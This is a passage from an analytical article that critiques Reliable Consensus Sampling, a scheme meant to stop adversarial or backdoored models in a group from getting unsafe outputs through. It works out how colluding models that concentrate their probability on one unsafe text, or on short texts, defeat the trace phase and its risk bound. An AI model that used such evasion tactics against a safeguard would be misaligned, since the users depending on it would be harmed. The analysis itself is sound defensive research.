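| Reliable Consensus Sampling, 10 rounds | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0% |

With three rounds, the trace phase turns five out of six abstentions into safe answers and the sixth into an unsafe one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than no answer. When the risk is a planted vulnerability, most operators would probably prefer no answer.

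Extra rounds are a better remedy here. Consensus sampling with ten rounds gives more safe answers than Reliable Consensus Sampling with three, and it never returns an unsafe one. Most runs stop early, so the average number of samples rises only from 2.3 to 3.6.

Extra rounds don't help when the safe models share no outputs. Suppose models 1, 2 and 3 always return the safe answers A, B and C respectively, while models 4 and 5 attack as before. At least three models give each output zero probability, so the overlap Z is zero and consensus sampling abstains however long it runs. The support score still distinguishes safe answers, which score 1, from unsafe ones, which score 0.02, so three rounds and a trace phase give a safe answer 93.6% of the time. This is the best case for the method, since Kalai and colleagues state that consensus sampling requires some overlap among the safe models.

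Going from three rounds to ten does not help in this second case. Every candidate has σ = 0, so there is no basis for shortlisting three of the ten. If the choice ignores content, all three are unsafe 6.4% of the time, as before.

Both results depend on the attackers spreading their probability. If models 4 and 5 agreed on a single output U, U would have a support score of 2 and beat every safe candidate.

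### Five properties

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* sets out five properties that a model group should have. The authors adapted them from distributed systems theory, which deals with networks of computers that must keep working when some fail. The last two columns give the authors' own verdicts.

| Property | Requirement | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
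| Safety | With a safe majority, the group's risk is at most n times the average risk of the s safe models, plus a negligible term | Yes | Yes |
| Liveness | A usable response always remains possible, even if it may be risky | No | Yes |
| Anti-collusion | Coordinated behaviour by up to f adversarial models doesn't significantly affect safety | No | Yes |
| Half-resilience | The group avoids catastrophic failure after it loses its safe majority | No | Yes |
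| Termination | The algorithm finishes in finite time | Yes | Yes |

Liveness and safety conflict when all R candidates are unsafe, because a group that must always answer then has to return an unsafe one. In a distributed database, liveness usually means that the system eventually completes a correct operation. The definition here is weaker because a harmful text also counts as a response, so a rule that returned any rejected candidate at random would satisfy it.

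The "no" for consensus sampling on liveness is clearly right when Z is zero but debatable when Z is above zero. In the second case, a user who receives nothing can resubmit the prompt, and the group will eventually answer. Each new attempt adds rounds and therefore risk, but the total risk stays bounded, as it does when R grows.

Anti-collusion and half-resilience have no numerical threshold. The definitions require that an attack not "significantly affect" safety and that the group remain "practically robust", so a proof could not settle either one. The support score gives a reason to expect some half-resilience. The main case studied is f = s, where half the models are adversarial and the safe models can still fill all the places in the sum. But this only protects safe outputs from the low probabilities that adversarial models assign them, and the attackers have more models with which to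 raise the probability of an unsafe output.

### The added cost

According to the paper, the trace phase adds n² log n steps for n models, which takes negligible time compared with writing an answer. For 100 models, that is roughly 66,000 elementary steps, whereas a language model with a billion parameters needs billions of arithmetic operations for each token.

The estimate is, if anything, too high. Consensus sampling already sorts the n probabilities of every candidate to calculate σ. The trace phase only sorts R stored values of σ and then adds up n − s numbers for each candidate on the shortlist. With 100 models and s = 51, that is about 2,500 additions. The slowest step is the same in both algorithms, because all n models must calculate the candidate's probability in every round. The paper's formula for the running time leaves this step out, since it counts only the time to draw samples.

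### Flipping a coin before the trace phase

In a compromise between the two algorithms, the group flips a coin after R rejections. Depending on the result, it either returns nothing or enters the trace phase.

With three rounds and the attack spread over 100 outputs, using a fair coin to decide whether the trace phase runs produces a safe answer 77.1% of the time, an unsafe answer 3.2% and no answer 19.7%. The unsafe share is half what it would be if the trace phase always ran. A biased coin would let an operator choose any point between consensus sampling and the full method.

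Under the usual definition of risk, this variant is safer, because returning nothing is never unsafe. The paper instead describes it as gaining efficiency by "sacrificing part of the safety". That description makes sense only under the measure used in the paper's tests, the share of runs in which a safe model produced the final response, because every abstention lowers that share. The gain in efficiency is also tiny, since the coin only skips a calculation that the paper itself calls negligible.

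### When models don't reveal their probabilities

Many companies sell access to a model without showing the probabilities behind its answers. Neither algorithm can run on such a model, and the authors acknowledge that this limits practical use. They propose a variant, Practical Reliable Consensus Sampling, in which each model rates how strongly it supports each candidate. These ratings replace the probabilities, and the other steps stay the same.

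The idea borrows from multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a question over a number of rounds and then settle it, for example by majority vote. According to the paper, debate has two weaknesses as a safety method: it requires the models to understand explicitly what is safe, and models that read each other's answers tend to conform. The paper's variant avoids the second problem because the models never see each other's ratings. The paper suggests it could also improve accuracy in mathematics, medicine and programming, but reports no tests of it.

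Ratings lack a constraint that the probability version depends on. A model's probabilities must sum to one, so a model that spreads its support over 100 unsafe outputs can give each only 0.01. With ratings from 0 to 1, however, models 4 and 5 could give all 100 outputs a 1. Each output would then have a support score of 2, the highest possible, and A and B could at best tie with them.

The guarantee for the sampling rounds doesn't apply to the trace phase either. It requires that a high probability make an output harder to accept by as much as it makes it easier to draw, which no longer holds when acceptance depends on ratings. An output that one adversarial model always returns could be accepted easily if the other models happen to rate it well.

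That makes the result depend on the models' judgement of what they are shown, which is close to the weakness the paper identifies in debate. In the image test by Kalai and colleagues, the pictures with hidden card numbers looked ordinary. A model that rates such a picture by its appearance would have no reason to mark it down, even if the model itself would almost never have produced that exact picture.

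## Which extreme models does the trace phase hold back, and which does it not?

The trace phase holds back models that would otherwise block a safe answer by giving it a low probability, but not models that all give the same unsafe answer a high probability. The support score α(y) is the sum of the n − s largest probabilities that the models give output y. Since n − s is also the number of adversarial models, all the probabilities in that sum can come from them.

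### Two models that agree on one answer

In the original five-model example, models 4 and 5 put all their probability on U. With s = 3 and three rounds, all three rounds fail in 39.4% of runs, and the trace phase then chooses among the three rejected candidates. U has a support score of 1 + 1 = 2, while A and B each have 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the trace phase returns U whenever U is among the candidates.

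When all three candidates are rejected, at least one of them is usually U. Each round draws U with probability 0.4 and always rejects it. It draws A or B with probability 0.6 and rejects five out of nine of them, so it produces a rejected safe candidate with probability 1/3. All three candidates are rejected and safe in only (1/3)³ = 3.7% of runs. In another 35.7%, all three are rejected but at least one is U, and the group returns U. The mixture returns U 40% of the time and consensus sampling never does, so adding the trace phase loses nearly all the protection. It turns almost ten abstentions into unsafe answers for each one it turns into a safe answer.

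These percentages, and those in the later examples, come from applying the published algorithm by hand. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* doesn't work through a case like this. The attack is the same as the one in which Reliable Consensus Sampling gave a safe answer 93.6% of the time, except that models 4 and 5 now concentrate their probability on the same unsafe output instead of spreading it over 100.

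Picking one of the three rejected candidates at random would be safer, and would return U in 21.5% of runs. Discarding all three and taking one new sample from the mixture would return U in 15.8% of runs.

No safe answer can outscore U here. The support score is the sum of two probabilities, so it can't exceed 2, and models 4 and 5 already give U a score of 2. Even if models 1 to 3 all returned A every time, A would only tie with U, and the algorithm has no rule for ties.

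### How far one model can move the score

The breakdown point, introduced earlier for means and medians, shows what went wrong. Dividing the support score by two gives the average of the two largest probabilities, which is on the same scale as the other rules. We can then compare two cases. In the first, all five models give an output probability 0, and an attacker changes one or two of those probabilities to 1. In the second, all five give it probability 1, and the attacker changes one or two to 0.

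| Score | One model raises it by | Two models raise it by | One model lowers it by | Two models lower it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five (mixture) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average of the three smallest (consensus sampling) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Average of the two largest (trace phase) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trace phase completely resists low probabilities from two models, which fixes the weakness of consensus sampling. However, it is vulnerable to high probabilities, which move its score further than they move a plain average.

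The paper's definition of anti-collusion covers both adversarial models that give unsafe responses a high probability and those that give safe responses a low probability. The argument that the trace phase has this property deals only with models that give safe responses a low probability.

### Long texts favour the most concentrated model

The attack on the five-model example is fragile. If models 4 and 5 split their probability evenly between two unsafe outputs, each output would score 1 and lose to A and B. A single adversarial model would also lose, with a score of 1 against 1.1.

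The attack is this fragile only because the safe models split their probability between just two answers. The earlier 200-token text, at 0.8 per token, had a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. If that is the highest probability any safe model gives it, its support score is at most 8 × 10⁻²⁰. Models 4 and 5 could spread their probability over 10¹⁹ unsafe texts, and each text would still score 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. If a single adversarial model always returned the same text, that text would score 1 and win easily, so the attack wouldn't require collusion.

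The support score favours the models that concentrate their probability most, whether or not they are safe, so a model that nearly always gives the same answer scores higher than one that varies its wording. Short answers also score higher than long ones. At the same probability of 0.8 per token, a 20-token text has a probability of about 1%, more than 10¹⁷ times that of the 200-token text. Even in a group with no adversary, the trace phase would therefore tend to return the shortest candidate, which could be a refusal or half an answer.

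Concentration is most harmful when the safe models share no answers. In the earlier group, models 1, 2 and 3 always give the answers A, B and C respectively. If models 4 and 5 always return U, then U scores 2 in the trace phase and each safe answer scores 1, so U is chosen if it is drawn even once in three rounds. This happens in 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% of runs, nearly twice the mixture's risk, because the attackers get three chances to put U on the list.

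### When the shortlist removes nothing

Only the shortlist could keep U out of the final choice, since σ is zero for U and 4/9 for A and B in the original example. But the shortlist keeps every candidate when R is no larger than s.

In most of the settings the paper allows, the shortlist removes nothing. The number of rounds is R = λ + 1, where λ is a security parameter, a number that cryptographers raise to get stronger protection. The number of models is n = kR + b, with positive constants k and b, and the shortlist size is s = ⌈(n + 1)/2⌉, the smallest majority. If k is 2 or more, n is larger than 2R, so s is larger than R and every candidate fits on the shortlist. For example, λ = 8, k = 2 and b = 1 give nine rounds, 19 models and a shortlist with ten places for nine candidates.

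With more rounds than s, the shortlist can help a lot. In the original example with ten rounds, U can win only if fewer than three of the ten rejected candidates are A or B, which happens in 0.4% of runs. This assumes that repeated draws take separate places on the list. The published pseudocode is ambiguous because it stores the candidates in a set, which would normally hold each one only once, but numbers the entries up to R. If repeats share a place, A, B and U all fit on a shortlist of three, and the group returns U in 4.5% of runs.

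The shortlist also depends on the safe models agreeing. In the earlier group, the safe models give three different answers. If each of them also gives U a probability of one in a million, σ for U is 2.5 in a million, while σ for A, B and C is still 0 because no two models share any of those answers. U then ranks first on the shortlist and also has the highest support score. With ten rounds, the group returns U in 99.4% of runs.

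### The risk bound

The abstract promises that the method "maintains a controllable risk threshold". The proof begins with this inequality:

risk of the group ≤ R × μ(U) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ(U)

Here μ(U) is the average risk of the s safe models, (1 − Z)^R is the probability that all R rounds fail, and ρ(U) is the probability that the trace phase returns an unsafe output once it starts. The first term, which is the R-robustness bound from consensus sampling, covers answers accepted during the rounds, and the second covers answers from the trace phase.

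The inequality is correct. In the original example, μ(U) is zero and the second term is 0.394 × 0.906 = 0.357, which is the group's entire risk. Whether the risk is under control therefore depends on the second term.

The proof sets no limit on ρ(U) except that it lies between 0 and 1. It is meant to show that (1 − Z)^R is negligible, which in cryptography means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as λ grows. At most f of the s smallest probabilities can come from adversarial models, so at least s − f come from safe ones. The proof assumes that these safe models' probabilities are positive, concludes that Z is above zero, and infers that (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows.

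The inference requires Z to stay well above zero. With Z = 4/15, as in the original example, 15 rounds bring the probability of failure below 1%. With Z at one in a million, reaching the same level takes about 4.6 million rounds. Language models usually give every text a positive probability, so Z is rarely exactly zero, but it can be extremely small for long texts.

Z can also shrink as R grows, because the paper increases the number of models along with the number of rounds. Suppose there are R rounds and 2R + 1 models, of which R + 1 are safe. Let the safe models be identical, which is as much agreement as they can have, and never unsafe. The R adversarial models give every safe answer zero. The s smallest probabilities for a safe answer are then R zeros and one positive value, so Z is 1/(R + 1). The probability that every round fails is

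(R / (R + 1))^R

The second factor is 42.2% for three rounds and 38.7% for nine, and it never falls below 1/e, or about 36.8%, however large R becomes. It is therefore not negligible even when the safe models agree perfectly. If the adversarial models all choose the same unsafe text and the safe models vary their answers, ρ(U) is close to 1. For nine rounds and 19 models, the group's risk is then 38.7%, compared with 47.4% for the mixture. The paper's safety property limits the risk to n × μ(U) plus a negligible amount, so the risk should be negligible here, where μ(U) is zero.

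The paper also argues that the risk will usually stay below its bound. The risk reaches the bound only if every safe model gives every unsafe output no more probability than any adversarial model does, a condition the paper calls "extremely difficult to satisfy in practice". But the original example satisfies it, since models 1 to 3 give U a probability of zero and models 4 and 5 give it a probability of one. Any attacker trying to promote unsafe outputs that safe models avoid would probably create much the same pattern.

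They also claim that n × μ(U) remains a valid limit as R goes to infinity. But the trace phase then almost never runs, so the answers follow the consensus distribution q*, whose risk can be as high as μ(U)/Z. The claim therefore holds in general only if Z is at least 1/n. Suppose the three safe models give different answers and each give U a probability of one in a million. Z is then also one in a million, and q* returns U every time, although the claimed limit for this group is five in a million.

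A different way of choosing among rejected candidates wouldn't remove this problem. Kalai and colleagues proved that no rule that always returns an answer can have a worst case below 1/Z.

### Ways to repair it

When Z is reasonably large, several changes would help. The table compares them on the original example, with models 4 and 5 both returning U. The last column gives the proven limit on risk as a multiple of the average risk of the s safest models.

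| Rule | Safe answer | Unsafe answer | Nothing | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling, 3 rounds | 60.6% | 0% | 39.4% | 3 times |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling, 3 rounds | 64.3% | 35.7% | 0% | none |
| The same, with a fair coin before the trace phase | 62.4% | 17.9% | 19.7% | none |
| Trace phase scored by the median, 3 rounds | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0% | none |
| Consensus sampling with slack L = 2, 3 rounds | 93.6% | 0% | 6.4% | 12 times |
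| Consensus sampling, 10 rounds | 95.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 10 times |

The coin is a poor form of partial abstention because its result doesn't depend on the candidates. It discards a list of three safe candidates as often as a list of three unsafe ones.

Replacing the support score with the median probability is a small change to the algorithm. A and B have a median of 0.4 and U has a median of zero, so the trace phase returns U only if all three rounds drew it. That happens in 0.4³ = 6.4% of runs, and models 4 and 5 can't raise this figure by choosing other distributions. Kalai and colleagues note that the s-th smallest probability, which is the median here, could replace the average of the s smallest in the acceptance rule with the same bounds, but their proof doesn't cover using it to rank rejected candidates.

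The median's advantage depends on the safe models agreeing. The next table gives the share of unsafe answers after three rounds, with ties broken at random.

| Safe models | Models 4 and 5 | Support score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answers A and B | Agree on one unsafe output | 35.7% | 6.4% |
| Share answers A and B | Spread over 100 unsafe outputs | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Give three different answers | Agree on one unsafe output | 78.4% | 40% |
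| Give three different answers | Spread over 100 unsafe outputs | 6.4% | 40% |

In the last two rows every output has a median of zero, so the choice is random. If the safe models gave U even a tiny probability, its median would be the only one above zero, and the 40% in the third row would rise to 78.4%. The median also still favours short texts, because it compares the probabilities of whole texts. A short unsafe text that the safe models give a probability of one in a billion would beat a 200-token safe text with a median of 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

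The rating-based variant of the trace phase would turn the model group into a panel of language models that grade answers. Researchers who use such panels face a similar choice. *RoPoLL* (2026) considers panels in which a minority of the judges may fail in arbitrary ways. Averaging the judges' scores can then produce an arbitrarily large bias, according to the summary of this result in *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026). *RoPoLL* therefore uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores.

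Two adversarial models out of five can push the median to either end of the range of the reliable scores, but not outside it. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) takes the median of five models' scores and claims that, with two adversarial models, it equals the median of the other three, which is too strong. If the reliable scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and both adversarial models report 0, the median of all five is 0.1, while the median of the reliable three is 0.2.

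That shift can cause serious errors when the reliable models disagree. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) reports a test with ten models, in which adversarial models gave low probabilities to cases that the group should have flagged, in order to hide them. The median missed 12.4% of these cases with no adversarial model, 27.6% with three and 92.6% with five.

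Narang and colleagues give some evidence that a median can reduce abstention. One of their rules takes the median of the probabilities from the original model and two altered versions of it. This rule abstained far less often than one that takes the minimum of the two altered versions' probabilities. We can infer little from this about attacks on the trace phase, because the original model was one of the three and the rule worked token by token.

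Slack does better than the median in the original example. Setting L = 2 multiplies the acceptance probability by four, so the algorithm accepts A or B the first time it draws either. In the 6.4% of runs where all three rounds draw U, it returns nothing, while the trace phase with the median returns U. With slack, the algorithm needs about 1.6 samples on average, compared with 2.3 without it. Extra rounds give a similar result and a slightly better guarantee but need 3.6 samples.

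*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes another defence, a feedback algorithm. If a later evaluation finds an answer unsafe, the algorithm excludes the model that gave that answer the highest probability from the group for similar prompts. In the original example, one such finding would remove model 4 or 5 and cut the risk from 35.7% to 6.1%, and a second would remove the other. This could work well for harms that people discover quickly. It is much weaker against hidden messages and planted vulnerabilities, because the attack may succeed without anyone discovering that the answer was unsafe.

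### Should the group always answer?

The argument for always answering is that ordinary work needs a response. This argument is strongest when the models are honest but word long answers differently. Consensus sampling may then abstain almost every time, although nearly every rejected candidate is harmless. Choosing any of these candidates would be more useful than abstaining, even if the method of choosing favours short texts.

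Experiments on panels without adversaries show that abstaining can sacrifice correct answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families on mathematics and science questions. On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, the panel was right 73.4% of the time when it answered everything. When it answered only if all four models agreed, it answered 53.4% of the problems and got 92.5% of those right. These figures imply that about half of its answers to the skipped problems would have been right, which might be good enough for a student checking homework but not for a hospital.

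Agreement is also an imperfect guide to when a group should answer, because a group that abstains whenever its members disagree will still return errors that they share. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same panel was right only 76.9% of the time when it was unanimous. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that final agreement among models on medical exam questions barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Final agreement scored 0.512 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a measure of how the models had reached agreement scored 0.696.

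In a November 2025 talk on his and his colleagues' work, Adam Kalai said that abstaining is "not the worst failure mode". He was mainly concerned with undetectable harms, and for those the claim is hard to dispute. Unlike a user who receives nothing, a user who receives a program with a hidden vulnerability doesn't know that something went wrong, and so has no reason to look for help elsewhere.

When the attackers in the original example spread their probability over 100 outputs, the trace phase adds about five safe answers for every unsafe one, so it is worth using if an unsafe answer does less than five times as much harm as a safe answer does good. When they agree on one output, it adds almost ten unsafe answers for every safe one, so it is worth using only if an unsafe answer does less than about a tenth as much harm as a safe answer does good. The attackers decide how to distribute their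 probability, so the operator can't choose between these cases.

By giving A and B zero probability, the attackers (models 4 and 5) also raise the share of runs that use the trace phase from 0.03% to 39.4%. They put the probability withheld from A and B on U, which determines what the trace phase usually returns.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a reply to the paper or a critique of the trace phase.

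## What did the tests of the trace phase find?

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports that Reliable Consensus Sampling returned an answer from a safe model in 68% to 83% of test runs, compared with 1% to 20% for consensus sampling. Part of this gap exists because the measure counts every abstention as a failure. The attackers were simulated, and the results suggest they did not use the attack that defeats the trace phase.

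### The simulated models

The tests used output probabilities from three openly available models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. These probabilities were collected on HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models comply. The safe models' distributions were built from these probabilities, and the adversarial distributions were perturbed versions of the safe ones.

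The paper doesn't explain how three models were used to simulate a whole group, or how large the perturbations were. If many of the simulated safe models were near-copies of each other, they agreed more than separately trained models would. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B is also an odd source of safe answers, because it is a moderation model that judges text instead of replying to prompts.

The number of rounds was always one more than a power of two, such as 5 or 9. The authors set s to the smallest majority of the group, whatever the true number of safe models, because an operator wouldn't know that number. They then tested three settings:

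- an adversarial minority
- a group in which half the models are adversarial
- collusion, in which adversarial models coordinate to promote unsafe answers

The first two settings may be almost the same. If the minority was as large as possible, they differ by only one adversarial model, for example nine out of 19 instead of ten.

The authors repeated the experiments 8,000 times. If each rate was calculated from that many runs, its random error is about one percentage point at most, so chance can't explain the differences between the algorithms. But repeating the experiments doesn't make the simulated distributions more realistic.

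The tests used only harmful requests, and returning nothing is a good response to those. This choice of prompts fits poorly with the argument that ordinary work needs an answer.

### What the safe rate measures

The main measure is the safe rate, the share of runs in which the final response came from a safe model. The authors did not check whether the responses were harmful, because signs like an opening "Sorry" or "Sure" are specific to current models, and because no one can prove that a language model used as a judge is correct.

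These are fair concerns, but an answer's source is a poor measure of its safety. Suppose models 4 and 5 in the five-model example behave exactly like model 2. Every answer is then A or B, so the risk is zero, but the safe rate is only 60% because 40% of the answers come from models 4 and 5.

For consensus sampling, the safe rate depends on which models supply the candidates as well as on the outputs. Kalai and colleagues used an equivalent procedure to limit hidden messages. It returns every output just as often as consensus sampling does, but draws all its candidates from the safe models. Two procedures with the same output distribution can therefore have safe rates of 60% and 100%.

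Outputs can be tested without a judge. In their synthetic experiment, Kalai and colleagues used 64-bit strings and counted a string as unsafe if certain positions spelled out a secret. Anyone with the key can check this, whichever model produced the string. A safe model can also produce the secret by chance, half the time for a one-bit secret and about once in 65,000 draws for a 16-bit secret.

### The results

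The next table gives the results averaged over all group sizes and numbers of rounds. The paper does not report the share of runs that end with an adversarial model's answer, so the table gives what remains after subtracting the only other outcomes, an answer from a safe model and no answer.

| Setting | Algorithm | From a safe model | From an adversarial model | Nothing | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
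| Adversarial minority | Consensus sampling | 20.39% | 7.82% | 71.79% | 22.60 |
| Adversarial minority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.88% | 17.12% | 0% | 24.26 |
| Half adversarial | Consensus sampling | 15.83% | 11.65% | 72.52% | 26.73 |
| Half adversarial | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 81.49% | 18.51% | 0% | 22.21 |
| Collusion | Consensus sampling | 1.45% | 15.60% | 82.95% | 21.43 |
| Collusion | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.90% | 32.10% | 0% | 18.42 |

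Averaged over the three settings, the safe rate rises from 12.56% to 77.42%, which the paper describes as a fivefold increase. However, the share of answers from adversarial models also rises in every setting, roughly doubling in the first and third. An operator who cares only about avoiding those answers would prefer consensus sampling in all three.

The paper doesn't compare either algorithm with the plain mixture. The mixture never abstains, so its safe rate equals the share of models that are safe, which is more than half in the first setting and about half in the second. By this measure, picking a model at random easily beats consensus sampling, although it offers no protection beyond the averaging itself. The improvement from about 50% to just over 80% is therefore a better measure of the trace phase than the improvement from 20%.

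Latency is the time from the start of sampling to the final response, and the paper gives no unit for it. Reliable Consensus Sampling runs the same rounds as consensus sampling and sometimes does extra work afterwards, so it can't be faster. Yet its measured latency is 17% lower with half the models adversarial and 14% lower under collusion. These differences and the average reduction of 8.31% that the paper reports must come from the measurement. The figures support the weaker claim that the two algorithms take about the same time.

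### Separating the trace phase from the rounds

Both algorithms run the same rounds, so subtracting one set of results from the other shows what the trace phase contributed. With an adversarial minority, the trace phase decided 71.79% of runs and raised the share of answers from safe models by 82.88 − 20.39 = 62.49 percentage points, so 87% of its answers came from safe models. The next table gives this calculation for each setting, along with consensus sampling's safe rate among the prompts it answered. Neither figure is in the paper.

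| Setting | Accepted answers from safe models | Trace-phase answers from safe models | Safe-model answers added per adversarial one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial minority | 72.3% | 87.0% | 6.7 |
| Half adversarial | 57.6% | 90.5% | 9.6 |
| Collusion | 8.5% | 80.1% | 4.0 |

The best evidence for the trace phase is that the support score did much better than random choice in all three settings. If about half the models are adversarial, roughly half the rejected candidates come from safe models, so choosing among them at random would be right about half the time.

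Extra rounds wouldn't close the gap in the share of answers that come from safe models. Cutting abstention from 71.79% to 5% would take at least nine times as many rounds, and that share would still be about 72% for consensus sampling. Under collusion, it would stay near 8.5%.

The 8.5% figure may not be as bad as it looks. As long as at least s models are safe, consensus sampling can return an output often only if the safe models also give it a fair amount of probability. Most of the accepted answers that adversarial models supplied may therefore have been texts that a safe model could easily have written, but the safe rate counts these the same as harmful answers.

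### Did the attackers concentrate their probability?

The trace phase fails when adversarial models put all their probability on the same unsafe output. The results suggest that the colluding models in the tests did not do this, or that there were few of them.

With nine rounds and 19 models, nine of which always return the same unsafe text, the trace phase returns that text whenever it is among the candidates, unless the safe models are just as certain of another text. Without that exception, a safe model's answer can win only if all nine candidates come from safe models, which happens in at most (10/19)⁹ = 0.3% of runs. With three rounds and seven models, three of them adversarial, this happens in at most 19% of runs. In the collusion tests, the trace phase returned a safe model's answer in 66% of runs.

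The image test by Kalai and colleagues included a concentrated attacker. For each prompt and key, the source that hid card numbers put all its probability on one doctored picture. Consensus sampling returned no doctored picture in 30 prompts, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 12%. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

A trace phase would have removed much of this protection when the number of rounds was small. This calculation assumes that the two ordinary sources have identical distributions and never produce a doctored picture. With three models and s = 2, the support score is the largest single probability, so a doctored picture scores 1 and any ordinary picture scores almost 0. With two rounds, Reliable Consensus Sampling would return a doctored picture 22.2% of the time. With four rounds, the shortlist would remove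 some doctored pictures and the rate would fall to 3.7%.

### Most answers fall outside the guarantee

Reliable Consensus Sampling uses the trace phase as often as consensus sampling abstains, which was in 72% to 83% of runs in these tests. The R-robustness guarantee applies only to answers accepted during the rounds, so it does not cover most of the answers that Reliable Consensus Sampling returned.

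The paper's safety proof treats the probability that all rounds fail as negligible, but in its own experiments failure was the usual outcome.

For a fixed group size, the safe rate also often peaked at a middle value of the security parameter λ. Under collusion, one such peak was at λ = 8, which means nine rounds. The paper doesn't explain the peak, and it is awkward for the method because raising a security parameter should make a system safer.

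The recomputed rates suggest a reason. Each extra round gives the trace phase another candidate to choose from, which helps if the earlier ones all came from adversarial models. But it also lets more runs accept an answer before the trace phase begins, and under collusion only 8.5% of accepted answers came from safe models, compared with 80.1% of trace-phase answers. With many rounds, this harm could outweigh the benefit.

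### Learning from unsafe answers

The authors also tested their feedback algorithm, Feedback-Optimized Reliable Consensus Sampling (F-RCS). It records each prompt and answer, along with the model that gave the answer the highest probability. If the answer is later judged unsafe, the group runs without that model on similar prompts.

Excluding the model that gave the answer the highest probability makes more sense than excluding the one that happened to draw it. A safe model might draw an unsafe text once in a million attempts, while an adversarial model gives the same text a probability close to 1.

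The authors explain the idea with an analogy to quantum physics. A model of unknown safety is in a "superposition" of safe and unsafe, and an evaluation makes it "collapse" into one of them. Models that gave an answer a high probability are "entangled" with models that gave it a low one, so a finding about that answer changes what we should believe about both groups. This is ordinary inference from evidence, and the algorithm uses no quantum mathematics. The analogy also implies giving more weight to models that gave an unsafe answer a low probability, but the algorithm only excludes models.

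The paper doesn't define when two prompts are similar, although this determines how widely each exclusion applies. The pseudocode also uses the same symbol for the model left out before the run and the model evaluated later. Taken literally, it would evaluate a model that had no part in the answer.

On average, around 90% of the models the feedback algorithm identified were adversarial, which the paper calls its accuracy. Since the adversarial models were a minority, picking a model at random would have found an adversarial one less than half the time. The figure doesn't measure what share of the adversarial models the algorithm found, and the paper reports no safe rates with the feedback switched on. The accuracy might be lower in a group with only a few adversarial models, where there are many more safe models to exclude by mistake.

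### What a wrongful exclusion costs

Suppose an evaluator mistakenly reports answer A as unsafe in the original five-model example, where models 4 and 5 always return U. The algorithm excludes model 1 because it gave A the highest probability. Only two of the four remaining models are safe, but s is still 3. The three smallest probabilities for U are now 0, 0 and 1, so the algorithm begins to accept U during the rounds.

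| Models in the group | Consensus sampling returns U | Reliable Consensus Sampling returns U |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0% | 35.7% |
| Model 4 excluded | 0% | 6.1% |
| Model 1 excluded | 50.0% | 54.2% |

(Three rounds, with s = 3 throughout.)

Feedback is still worthwhile for Reliable Consensus Sampling in this example. If an exclusion has a 90% chance of removing model 4 and a 10% chance of removing model 1, the expected risk falls from 35.7% to 10.9%. For consensus sampling, the same exclusion raises the expected risk from 0% to 5%.

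Lowering s to 2 after the mistake doesn't fix the trace phase. All three candidates would then have an acceptance probability of zero, and only two of them would fit on the shortlist. If those two are chosen at random, the trace phase would return U in 75% of runs, while consensus sampling would return nothing.

An attacker could try to cause such mistakes by reporting harmless answers as unsafe, or by promoting unsafe texts that a safe model happens to give the highest probability. The authors require that models can't later deny or alter the probabilities they reported, and suggest enforcing this with a blockchain. That would protect the records but wouldn't prevent false reports about which answers were unsafe.

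Even a correct exclusion requires at least one unsafe answer, so removing nine adversarial models requires at least nine such answers for each kind of prompt.

### Later tests

Narang and colleagues ran the closest later test, which included consensus sampling but not the trace phase. Besides their experiments with prefixes and animal preferences, they trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to recognise what a user wants from a short request. They also trained one, two or three of the copies on examples of harmful medical advice and the rest on benign advice. Another language model, gpt-5-mini, judged the medical answers.

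Consensus sampling gave almost no harmful advice because it answered almost none of the medical questions. When abstentions were counted as failures, it also recognised fewer requests correctly than the rules that compared the models token by token. The original model recognised 65.8% of these requests correctly. New models trained on the output of one token-level rule recognised 86.4% to 87.5% correctly, answered every request, and gave harmful advice in 2.5% to 5% of their medical answers.

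This result supports the complaint that consensus sampling abstains too often with real models, at least when the operator assumes that only one model is safe. It isn't evidence that the rejected answers were worth returning, because up to three of the four copies had learned to give harmful advice.

The July 2026 version of *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* links to the authors' code, which should make it easier to test other attacks. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication, tested the trace phase with models trained to do harm, or checked whether the answers it returns are correct or useful.

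## How much accuracy does the reweighting cost?

Any rule that limits a model's influence changes the group's answers even when every model is honest. In that case the change adds no safety, so it is a drawback unless it improves the answers, which it sometimes does.

### Two ways to measure the loss

One measure is how closely the group's distribution matches the average of the safe models' distributions, which an operator who knew the safe models could sample directly. The standard distance for this is total variation:

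TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

The sum runs over all outputs y. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outputs. If it is 0.1, the probability of any category of answers differs by at most ten percentage points between the two distributions. Kalai and colleagues note that, for two models, the common mass Δ is one minus their total variation distance.

In the original five-model example, the safe models' average is 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. When models 4 and 5 put all their probability on U, the mixture is 0.4 away from this average and the consensus distribution q* matches the average exactly. When they put it all on B instead, the mixture is 0.2 away and q* is 0.29 away. The mixture's distance cannot exceed f/n, because the adversarial models contribute exactly that share of the mixture. But the distance of q* can come close to 1 when the safe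 models share no answers.

With honest models only, the safe average is the mixture itself, and then q* does have a limit:

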